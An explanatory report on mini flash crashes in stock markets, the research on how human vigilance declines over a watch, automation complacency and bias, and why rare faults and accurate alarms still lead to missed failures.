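Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, extended this work to more recent markets with much more precise timestamps. They studied 100 frequently traded American shares in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines alone had 444 events on 28 January 2021, during a short squeeze, in which investors who have bet on a falling price must buy shares as it rises. Without those events, the 2021 total is 1,017, almost double the 2014 figure rather than almost triple. The two samples share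 only 81 companies, and two years are too few to establish a trend.

The similarities between the two years are more informative. In both, most events occurred just after the main trading session opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 4:00, when fewer orders tend to be waiting. The largest price jumps generally went with small amounts of trading. The spread, the difference between the best buying and selling prices, began to widen before the events started. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that traders cancel waiting orders, which leaves gaps in the list of orders, and that an incoming order then moves the price across a gap. Either a person or a program could cancel the waiting orders and send the incoming one.

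They also claim that the events do not depend on the mix of traders, since similar patterns appeared in 2007 and 2008, 2014 and 2021. That claim is too strong, because fast programs handled a large share of American trading in all of those years, so there is no market without them to compare. The data also do not identify who cancelled the orders. The timing and the widening spreads do support thin trading as a common condition for these events, though fast programs may contribute to it by withdrawing their orders.

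Golub and colleagues found that in 38 percent of the events they studied, traders cancelled the best displayed offers faster than the public data service could report the change. Someone following the crash on that service would have seen offers that no longer existed.

### People and robots in the laboratory

Researchers running an experiment know which traders are human, which most market records don't show. In *Evidencing the "Robot Phase Transition" in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, Cartlidge and Cliff had 24 students trade in groups of six, each group alongside six robots with matching instructions about what to buy or sell. The robots became active every 10, 5, 1 or 0.1 seconds. If people and robots mixed freely, about half of all trades would be between two people or two robots.

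With the slowest robots, 47.5 percent of trades were between two people or two robots. That proportion rose to 53.5 percent at 5 seconds, 54.2 percent at 1 second and 58.5 percent at a tenth of a second, and only the last was reliably above half. The fastest robots traded with each other more than chance would predict, which is consistent with what Johnson and colleagues propose. But the separation grew gradually, with no sudden change near human reaction time, and even at the highest speed more than four in ten trades were between a person and a robot.

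The experiment is a fairly weak test. It included only five or six usable markets at each speed, and all the robots also woke whenever a new order or trade appeared, so the slow ones were not consistently slow. Even the fastest robots were more than three thousand times slower than London's quickest traders. Cartlidge and Cliff acknowledge in their 2018 chapter that the market was too constrained to produce sudden price crashes, so the separation is indirect evidence at best.

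Speed had no clear effect on how well the market as a whole worked, either. Traders captured between 98.1 and 98.4 percent of the available profit, whichever robots were present. *Too Fast Too Furious*, which reports an earlier experiment by the same group (Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues), had found that faster robots can make markets less efficient.

More direct evidence on crashes comes from an experiment described in the University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*. Participants could launch, stop and replace trading robots whenever they liked while also trading by hand. Flash crashes and sudden price surges occurred early in these sessions, and none occurred in comparison sessions where people could only trade by hand. *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), apparently the published account of the same work, describes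 the experiment as the first to give participants full control over their robots. The results support the view that adding robots can cause crashes. But because the crashes came early, inexperience with the robots may have mattered as much as the robots' speed.

### Recovery and lasting harm

Braun and colleagues measured recovery as the share of a price move that later trading had undone:

r = (price at the end of the event − later price) / (price at the end − price at the start)

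If a share falls from $100 to $98 and then trades at $99.50, r is (98 − 99.50) / (98 − 100), or 0.75, so the price has made up three-quarters of its loss. In only about a quarter of the events from 2007 and 2008 had the price almost recovered after a single trade. Fewer than 40 percent recovered completely within a hundred trades, and in about 30 percent the price reversed less than a fifth of its fall or rise. Henrichs and colleagues found similar patterns in 2014 and 2021, except that in 2021 spikes reversed less than crashes did. They suggest that traders in a rising market were content to keep trading at the higher price.

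The fastest recoveries almost certainly happened without human intervention, because nobody had time to step in. Automatic intervention is harder to rule out. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that briefly suspended automatic trading in a share after a large enough price move. Johnson and colleagues think the quick rebounds in their examples probably came from an automatic response by the exchange or from other programs taking the chance to profit. None of these studies separates unaided recoveries from those that had such help.

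A rebound also doesn't reimburse anyone who sold at the lower prices. The seller of 1,100 shares in the example above receives an average of $49.75 each, $275 less in total than at the original price of $50.00.

Others can lose as well, because trading stays expensive after the crash has ended. Golub and colleagues found that the average spread between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges rose from 0.24 percent in the minute before each event to 0.58 percent in the minute after, and was still wide when that minute ended. Someone who bought $10,000 worth of shares and sold them again at those prices would lose about $58 to the spread instead of $24. The number of shares that buyers were seeking at the best price fell by 19 percent, and the number on offer fell by 9 percent. Some of these changes may have started before the events, since Henrichs and colleagues saw spreads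 widen shortly before the events they studied. Golub and colleagues did not follow the market beyond a minute, so the lasting effect on an ordinary share remains unknown.

Occasionally the damage is permanent. In March 2012 the exchange company BATS first offered its own shares to the public. According to Golub and colleagues, the price fell from $15.25 to a small fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds, as a series of sweep orders went through on the rival exchange NASDAQ. BATS withdrew the shares indefinitely later that day.

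Whether small crashes can set off larger ones is much less certain. Johnson and colleagues noticed that the ten shares with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, and suggested a hidden link with the financial crisis of 2008. They compared the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage. Braun and colleagues also found the events concentrated in finance, with about 33 per financial company against an average of 12 for all companies. But they found that events became more frequent as the crisis took hold, which they attribute to more frequent large orders. If they are right, the crisis caused the small crashes, which seems the simpler explanation.

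*The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash* (Levine, Hale and Floridi, 2017) links a sudden plunge in the return on American government bonds to mini flash crashes in shares. The return plunged at 9:33 on 15 October 2014 and recovered within twelve minutes. In the three minutes before the plunge, just after the share market opened, there were thirteen mini flash crashes in shares. Over the previous ten weekdays, the same three minutes had averaged 2.5 such crashes, with no more than five on any day. Levine and colleagues think that trading programs detected the instability and moved money out of shares and into bonds, which investors treat as a safe haven.

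The researchers accept that they cannot show direct cause and effect, and they examined only three exchanges and one crash in the bond market. The cluster of small crashes is striking, but bad news that morning could have both thinned out the share market and sent investors into bonds.

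## How long people can stay watchful

Mini flash crashes end before anyone can react, but slower faults leave an attentive person ample time to respond. Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how long people can keep paying attention. They use *vigilance* to mean staying ready to detect rare signals over a long period, and *vigilance decrement* to mean the fall in detections, or the slowing of responses, as the task goes on.

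### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the small blips that revealed German submarines. Although they had extensive training and strong reasons to stay alert, they missed more and more blips as their watches went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about keeping tank crews alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his main results in 1948.

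Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a kind of clock. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report the double jump. Shalev counts 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Both could be right if each half-hour included ten minutes with no signals. At 12 per half-hour, a two-hour watch would contain 48 double jumps in 7,200 seconds, or one every two and a half minutes on average.

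Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, or roughly one more missed jump in every twelve, then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Shalev calls the decline drastic, which seems a little strong, though the extra misses might have been serious for a convoy.

Mackworth also had some people watch for half an hour, rest for half an hour and then watch again, and the break restored their performance completely. Others watched for the full two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft, with a warning to expect more signals once it entered a danger zone. The warning had no effect, so it is hard to know whether the telephone message worked because it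 was encouraging or because the ringing interrupted the monotony.

### When the decline starts and what steepens it

*Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) collected 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. The combined results showed a pattern only when Teichner grouped the studies by how many signals people detected at the start. On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points from its starting level, with half of that loss coming within 15 minutes and almost all of it within 35.

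The average is rough. Detection fell by less than 10 points in about half the studies, and Teichner fitted the curves by eye. Few of the studies had measured detection before the watch began, so he used the best score from the first half-hour as the starting level. The best of several scores is often partly luck, so this would exaggerate the later decline. But many studies reported only one score for every 20 or 30 minutes, which would hide an early decline.

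On more demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes. When the psychologist Harry Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, detections began to fall from the first signal instead of after five or ten minutes. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people respond to targets while doing a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes. The decline began at different times for different measures of performance, especially when the targets came quickly.

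People have more trouble staying watchful when signals are faint or brief. Teichner describes experiments with a continuously sweeping clock hand that occasionally paused. When the pauses lasted 0.6 or 0.8 seconds, people missed only a few more as time went on, but they missed far more when the pauses were shortest. Detection generally improves as signals last longer, up to about four seconds. In another experiment, researchers made the sounds louder halfway through the session, and people detected more signals for the rest of it.

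People also detect fewer signals and respond more slowly when they inspect 30 events a minute than when they inspect five, and their performance tends to decline faster over time. This happens even when the proportion of events that are signals stays the same, so it isn't only because the signals are harder to find among more harmless events. Irregular timing makes the task harder, probably because people can no longer rest between events.

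More complicated displays do not always make performance decline faster. In several experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly fell over several hours. But people missed many signals throughout, so steady performance is not necessarily good.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports the British psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that detections do not decline when the signal persists. This is especially useful for designing warnings, because a distracted watcher who would miss a brief flicker in a column of prices can later notice a warning that stays on the screen until somebody acknowledges it. The watcher may still take longer to notice it, so a lasting warning helps only if the fault leaves enough time.

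### Failing to see a fault or hesitating to report it

A watcher who reports fewer faults late in a shift may have become worse at telling faults from normal activity, or may just want more evidence before raising the alarm. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as correct detections.

The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some evidence of a fault. The amount varies randomly, but on average it is higher for real faults than for harmless events. The watcher reports a fault whenever the evidence passes a certain threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

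d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A common measure of the criterion is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

and a higher value means a more reluctant watcher.

Suppose a watcher starts by detecting 80 percent of faults and raising a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless events. Sensitivity is 0.842 − (−1.645), or 2.49. An hour later the watcher detects only 65 percent of faults, but false alarms have fallen to 2 percent. Sensitivity is now 0.385 − (−2.054), or 2.44, while the criterion has risen from 0.40 to 0.83. The watcher can still distinguish faults from harmless events nearly as well but has become more reluctant to report a fault. If false alarms had stayed at 5 percent, sensitivity would have dropped to 2.03.

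In both cases the watcher misses 15 more faults in every hundred, but the remedies differ. A clearer display would help a watcher who can no longer tell a fault from a harmless event. It would do less for one who can tell them apart but is tired of stopping the system for nothing. That watcher might respond better to a manager who doesn't complain about false alarms. The reluctance to stop the system may be reasonable, because with a thousand harmless events an hour, the change in the example reduces false alarms from 50 an hour to 20.

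Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement comes from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal or from a loss of sensitivity. That year Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, whereas J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a sweeping clock hand, found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile these findings. Participants in his experiment listened to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Some had to notice a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others had to notice when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering its usual loudness. Hits and false alarms declined in every group, but sensitivity fell only for those who had to rely on memory at the faster rate.

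This rule did not hold up when See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies in 1995. They found some loss of sensitivity in the vast majority of the conditions. The average effect size was 0.71, meaning the loss was about 0.7 times the typical random variation in the scores. Among fast tasks with simple sights or sounds, the effect size was 0.72 when people had to rely on memory and 0.74 when they didn't.

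A later paper by Thomson and colleagues argues that some of that loss may be an illusion. In an easy task, people may make almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become more reluctant to respond, their hits can fall but their false alarms can't fall much further, so the formula gives a lower sensitivity. The researchers tested this by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, they added tempting wrong answers, the names of creatures without four legs, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only the right answers with the tempting wrong ones, they found that the criterion became stricter and sensitivity did not change.

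Klein and Feltmate think that dismissing every loss of sensitivity goes too far, and one experiment about animal words is not enough to justify doing so. Still, recent work mostly suggests that people become more reluctant to report signals and less attentive. McCarley and Yamani compared how well people detected signals of different strengths early and late in a task, and at first found that sensitivity fell too. Other researchers used the same approach and found only a stricter criterion for reporting a signal and more lapses of attention. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) cites a 2026 paper in which McCarley, Yamani and three colleagues reported the same two changes and a change in guessing, but no change in sensitivity.

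### Lapses

A lapse complicates the calculation because someone who isn't looking reports nothing. Suppose the watcher from the example spends a fifth of the second hour thinking about something else. Hits fall from 80 percent to 64, and false alarms from 5 percent to 4. The formulas now give a sensitivity of 2.11 and a criterion of 0.70, as if the watcher had become less perceptive and more cautious, although neither measure changed while the watcher was paying attention.

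Researchers usually measure lapses with the psychomotor vigilance task. A timer starts on a screen at irregular intervals, and the participant presses a key as fast as possible to stop it. The participant doesn't have to identify or choose anything, so a rested person should respond in a little over 200 milliseconds, about as fast as in the bull's-eye test. Researchers conventionally count any response of 500 milliseconds or more as a lapse.

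The test normally takes ten minutes or less and is very sensitive to lost sleep. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects from both partial and total sleep loss, even in a three-minute version. This makes it a plausible check on whether somebody is fit to start a night shift. It is less useful for predicting whether that person will recognise a subtle fault, because the signal in the test is a running timer, which everyone recognises.

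Luna and colleagues distinguish *arousal vigilance*, the ability to keep responding quickly, from *executive vigilance*, the ability to keep detecting rare signals and choosing the right response. Their test measures both. Participants mostly judge the direction of an arrow, but sometimes they have to respond to a timer, and sometimes the arrow is slightly out of line and they have to press a different key. As the session goes on, they respond to the timer more slowly and erratically, with more lapses, and notice fewer of the displaced arrows.

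### Why attention fades

One explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can replenish it. Parasuraman's experiment with tones fits this well, since sensitivity fell only in the most demanding condition. But this explanation does not account for why people also do badly when there is very little to do. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which performance declined markedly under both low and high mental load but held steady in between. Another study did not find the same pattern.

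A rival explanation is that the monotonous task bores people, so their minds wander and they miss signals. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) tested this with 310 students in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*. Digits flashed on a screen for ten minutes, and the students pressed the space bar for every digit except 3. The task paused 15 times for the students to rate their focus from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task).

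Between the first and last thirds of the task, accuracy fell by about 7 percent while the average rating for mind-wandering rose from 1.44 to 1.82. The students whose minds increasingly wandered also tended to lose more accuracy (correlation −0.48), and their reaction times grew more erratic. This is good evidence that the two go together, but mind-wandering may not be the cause, since people who are doing badly at a dull task may give up and start to daydream. The digit 3 appeared only 15 times, and the task requires people to hold back a habitual response, which is almost the opposite of waiting for something to happen.

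Other researchers attribute the decline to motivation and control. Some propose that people unconsciously and continually weigh the benefit of watching against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about. Others propose that people keep their mental resources but become less able to direct them at the task, so they drift towards unrelated thoughts. Mackworth's telephone message is some of the stronger evidence for these explanations, because a few words of encouragement should not have revived people if an hour of watching had simply exhausted them.

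Improvement after a telephone call does not settle whether a tired watcher was depleted or unmotivated. Hemmerich and colleagues describe a theory in which brain cells draw on a small reserve of stored energy when a task seems worth the effort, so a depleted watcher could still improve for a while after a call. Rewards improve performance only briefly, which fits this theory as well as it fits the motivational ones.

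Motivation also had a smaller effect in Schwartzman and colleagues' study than Lupiáñez and colleagues suggest. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that increasing motivation and interest lessens the decline, but the experimenters only asked the students afterwards how motivated they had been, rather than trying to increase their motivation. The more motivated students reported a smaller rise in mind-wandering and had steadier reaction times, but their accuracy did not fall significantly less than other students'.

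Lupiáñez and colleagues are more convincing when they conclude that no single theory explains the whole decline in vigilance. A watcher could miss as many signals from boredom at 3 p.m. as from exhaustion at 3 a.m.

### Watching outside the laboratory

The psychologist Peter Hancock has objected that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the experiments themselves. People decline, on this view, because somebody has made them stare at something pointless. They did not choose the task, and nothing bad happens if they miss a signal. (Rats and jumping spiders show a similar decline, but nobody asked them either.)

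Mammogram reading offers some support for Hancock. The stakes are high, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which readers' sensitivity to signs of cancer did not fall with time. Automated driving offers evidence against Hancock, since drivers in realistic and dangerous situations get worse at detecting critical events as a journey goes on. Researchers have found similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring, and the wartime radar crews were well motivated.

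The display may explain more of the difference between the mammogram and driving results than motivation does. A mammogram stays still until the reader has finished with it, and people generally perform better when they control the pace. A hazard on the road can appear at any time and may be gone in a few seconds. Trading screens are much more like the road. The mammogram result also covers only sensitivity, so readers may still become more reluctant to report what they see.

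Laboratory training may also exaggerate the decline, because participants usually practise with far more frequent signals than they get in the test. In *Signal Detection and Decision Interval* (1965), for example, groups of housewives practised with ten signals in about three minutes before watching a clock on television monitors. People who expect signals at that rate will report too many at first, then fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. An analysis of 30 published studies found strong support for this explanation of why people's criterion for reporting a signal becomes stricter. A trader with ten years' experience already knows that faults are rare, so may start the day with the strict criterion that a laboratory volunteer takes half an hour to acquire.

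That would make the trader's performance more stable, but not better. Signals are also more common in the laboratory than in real work. Mackworth's watchers had 12 every half-hour, while somebody supervising a well-built trading program might see one serious fault a year. As signals become rarer, people miss a larger share of them and take longer to respond. Laboratory studies may therefore overstate how much performance declines during a watch and understate how many faults people miss from the start. People also miss faults because they trust a system that usually works, and time on watch does not capture this effect.

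### What breaks, feedback and caffeine can do

The simplest remedy is a half-hour break, which fully restored performance in Mackworth's study. Two people could each get this break by taking turns every half-hour, but that would require twice the staff. Moving a tired watcher to another screen would be cheaper but might not work as well, because Mackworth's participants rested during their break.

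Shorter breaks can help too. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people watched a clock like Mackworth's and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double jumps and responded to the light more slowly as time passed. With a 30-second interruption every five minutes, both declines were much smaller. The interruptions took up about a tenth of the session, but something else would have to monitor the system during each one.

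Breaks can at most restore the detection rate a person has when fresh. If Teichner's average is right, that rate falls by about 10 percentage points in total. Someone who detects 80 percent of signals when fresh and 70 percent when tired would return to 80 percent with perfect breaks. Dealing with the 20 percent they still miss requires a better display, more training or an automatic limit.

Mackworth found that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or eliminate the decline. Such feedback is easy to give in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows when every signal occurred. A supervisor who encounters one real fault a year can get feedback on real faults only that often, and nobody can give immediate feedback on a fault that everyone has missed.

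In one experiment that Hemmerich and colleagues describe, caffeine improved arousal vigilance, the kind that depends on responding quickly, while moderate exercise reduced the decline in executive vigilance, which is closer to what a supervisor needs. Caffeine therefore probably helps a drowsy trader respond faster, but does not necessarily help the trader recognise when to respond. A later comparison found a benefit from light exercise but none from vigorous exercise, so it is too early to recommend a particular intensity.

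Researchers have also tried passing weak electric currents through the scalp. Some studies report more detections or fewer lapses, but many found no effect on how well people detect rare signals. The results vary with the type of current and the part of the brain stimulated, and it is not yet reasonable to ask night-shift workers to use this method.

Changing the task may give better results. Over a long watch, people generally detect sounds more reliably than sights, and they do better still with a signal they can both see and hear. Training can help when the signal is always the same. Fisk and Schneider (1981) gave participants several hundred practice trials, until they could recognise the signal almost without effort, and their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. Performance declined only in tasks that still required deliberate attention. Such practice is easy to arrange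 for a standard alarm but not for a new kind of software fault.

### Why there is no safe number of minutes

A half-hour limit on each watch would be rather late to prevent the decline in vigilance, because most of the average decline has happened by then. According to Teichner's figures, half the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes.

Any time limit also depends on how many misses are acceptable. A watcher might detect 95 percent of faults at first, 90 percent after 15 minutes and 85 percent after an hour. If the firm can tolerate missing one fault in ten, the watch should last 15 minutes. If it can tolerate missing one in five, this decline sets no limit. If a harder display lowers the starting rate to 85 percent, the watcher falls short of the stricter standard from the first minute.

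Hemmerich and colleagues note that the usual pattern of vigilance, a steep fall followed by a gentler one, appears in group averages but rarely fits individuals well. The same person's performance also changes with sleep and the time of day.

A firm could try to measure how long its own staff can stay watchful at their screens, but real faults are too rare to count, so it would have to stage some. If staff caught 18 of 20 staged faults in the first quarter-hour and 16 of 20 in the last, the drop from 90 to 80 percent could easily be chance. Staging many more faults would give a more reliable answer, but it would also make them common enough to keep people unusually alert.

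## Why rare failures of reliable automation are missed

When an automated system nearly always works, its supervisor checks it less closely, a habit known as automation complacency. This can happen even to a well-rested supervisor who has just started work. Staged faults keep supervisors alert because people watch a system more closely when it often goes wrong.

Checking less often can seem reasonable to the supervisor. Suppose a trader checks a program every five minutes over a 2,000-hour working year, and the program develops one serious fault. The trader would make 24,000 checks and find nothing wrong in nearly all of them. Anyone with other work will start to skip some.

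### Steady and changing automation

Raja Parasuraman, who ran the experiment with tones, later tested complacency directly with Molloy and Singh. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions but missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

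For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the percentage alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied. Some people in the constant group had a routine that was always poor, so trust in a good system doesn't fully explain the result. Perhaps changes in reliability remind people to check the routine.

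When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. They were able to see the failures, so when they missed them while also steering an aircraft and managing fuel, they were probably looking somewhere else.

The automation in these sessions failed repeatedly, whereas a real supervisor may encounter only one failure. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman used a similar simulation in which the automation failed just once in half an hour. Among people who also had to steer and manage fuel, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the same display did about equally well early and late. But detection also declined on a much simpler monitoring task done alone, so competing work doesn't fully explain the decline.

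Complacent supervisors miss failures because they don't look. Supervisors who do look can still miss them because of automation bias, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. They add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. A clerk who opens a loan application already marked "approve" is therefore more likely to approve it than one who judges it first. A flashing light might prompt a complacent supervisor to look, but it would do little for the clerk, who is already looking at the screen.

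### The hardest task and the least practice

Looking at the right moment only helps if the person knows what to do. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes people less likely to know. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks tend to be difficult, and automating the easier ones takes away the practice that would help people do them.

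Bainbridge's main example is the control room of an industrial plant. An experienced operator can move the plant smoothly to a new level of output with very few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and overcorrects. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may be a beginner again when it fails. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something is already wrong. If the readings then start to swing, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the operator is overcorrecting.

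People who take over from automation may also not know the current situation. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer in a hurry has no time to do this. A trader who suddenly has to close positions that a program acquired is in much the same state.

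If a computer can make decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable. But a company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, and Bainbridge concludes that such a supervisor has "an impossible task".

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump automatically keeps a leaking tank full, the water level looks normal until water leaks out faster than the pump can replace it. The operator then discovers a large leak instead of a small one. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously and raise an alarm when they are compensating more than usual.

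*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument with few measurements. Bainbridge also overstates Mackworth's evidence by citing it for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's watchers got worse after half an hour, but they still caught most of the double jumps. The argument about lost practice is stronger and doesn't depend on this claim. Bainbridge reports that managers at one plant had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The operators presumably found the work dull, but running the process by hand also kept up their skills.

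Bainbridge suggests some simple remedies, such as having operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to cover general strategies as well as particular responses. Where stopping is easy and cheap, the system should stop itself. Where a failure develops within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and says the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

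Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents, and describe software developers who become so distant from the code they review that they struggle to fix even simple problems. Some developers also assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time while the agent behaves well, but they give developers less practice at reading code, a skill they need when the agent makes mistakes. Some of this evidence comes from developers' own accounts, so it is still uncertain how much skill they lose.

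### How rarity changes a search

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when they have no automation to trust. In a typical experiment, people look through a series of pictures and report whether each contains a target. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, people went from missing 7 percent of targets to missing 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It occurs even when people can study each picture for as long as they like, unlike the misses on Mackworth's clock, where the signal vanished after a moment.

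Experts also miss rare targets in their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the daily work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The researchers spread the cases over nine months, so cancer still appeared in only about 1 percent of the mammograms the radiologists read. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30 percent. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study, and missed only 12 percent of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six.

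The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how rare cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the extra misses in the clinic, because it should have been higher there, where the patients appeared to be real. But a false alarm in the laboratory led to no further tests, which may have made the readers more willing to flag a case as suspicious. Their false alarm rate was somewhat higher in the laboratory, at 27 percent against 20 percent in the clinic, though this difference could be due to chance. A cleaner comparison is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

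*The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, covers still rarer targets, using millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the difference. A trader watching for a rare fault also has few chances to learn what it looks like.

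Eye-tracking studies show that people often never look directly at a rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading theory that explains these two errors with two thresholds. One, called the criterion in signal detection theory, is how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target. The other is how long the person searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people want more evidence and give up sooner, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object changes much less. Habit also contributes, since people who have pressed "nothing there" many times in a row tend to press it again.

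Feedback can make this worse. People who are told after each picture that it contained no target become more confident that the next one won't either. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. But Mackworth found that feedback helped people stay watchful, so its effect probably depends on what it teaches them to expect. People who supervise reliable software get feedback that discourages vigilance each time a day ends without a fault.

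Boredom may explain more of these misses than most researchers had assumed. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10 percent of the displays for some people and 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind-wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

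But mind-wandering made people slower to decide that a display had no target, while people in the rare-target group decided faster, so something else must lead people to give up early. Dewis and colleagues also found the effect without giving feedback, so feedback can't be necessary in every task.

The most practical remedy so far is to make targets less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people missed fewer targets when researchers mixed in extra displays containing known targets and told them afterwards whether they had found those targets. Staged faults could therefore make traders more watchful, although they would spoil a measurement of how watchful traders normally are. The benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared in the extra displays, so a firm that staged duplicate orders would mostly improve its traders' ability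 to spot duplicate orders.

Bainbridge warns against staging extra computer failures just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### An alarm that is right once in a hundred

Bainbridge proposes automatic alarms to catch rare faults. An alarm applies the same checks to every order, regardless of the time of day or how many earlier orders were fine. However, when faults are rare enough, most of the alerts from even a very accurate alarm are false.

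Suppose one order in 10,000 is faulty. An alarm flags 99 percent of faulty orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged order really is faulty:

P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) / [P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) + P(alarm | no fault) × P(no fault)]

= (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

If 100 of a million orders are faulty, the alarm flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 sound orders, or 9,999. About one in a hundred of the resulting 10,098 alarms is true.

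Making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every faulty order, the proportion of true alarms would rise only from 0.98 to 0.99 percent. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but their rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to one in 10,000 sound orders, for about half the alarms to be true. A second check could achieve this if it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Requiring both checks to agree would flag 98 faulty orders and about 100 sound ones. In practice, odd but harmless orders will often trigger both checks, so the gain would be smaller.

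The alarm is still useful, because it narrows the search from one fault in 10,000 orders to one in about 100 flagged orders. But cancer also appeared in about 1 percent of the mammograms when the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cases. If people checking flagged orders missed the same share, they would catch about 69 of the 99 faults. This figure is only a rough guide because checking orders differs from reading mammograms, but there is no reason to expect people to check the ten-thousandth flagged order as carefully as the first.

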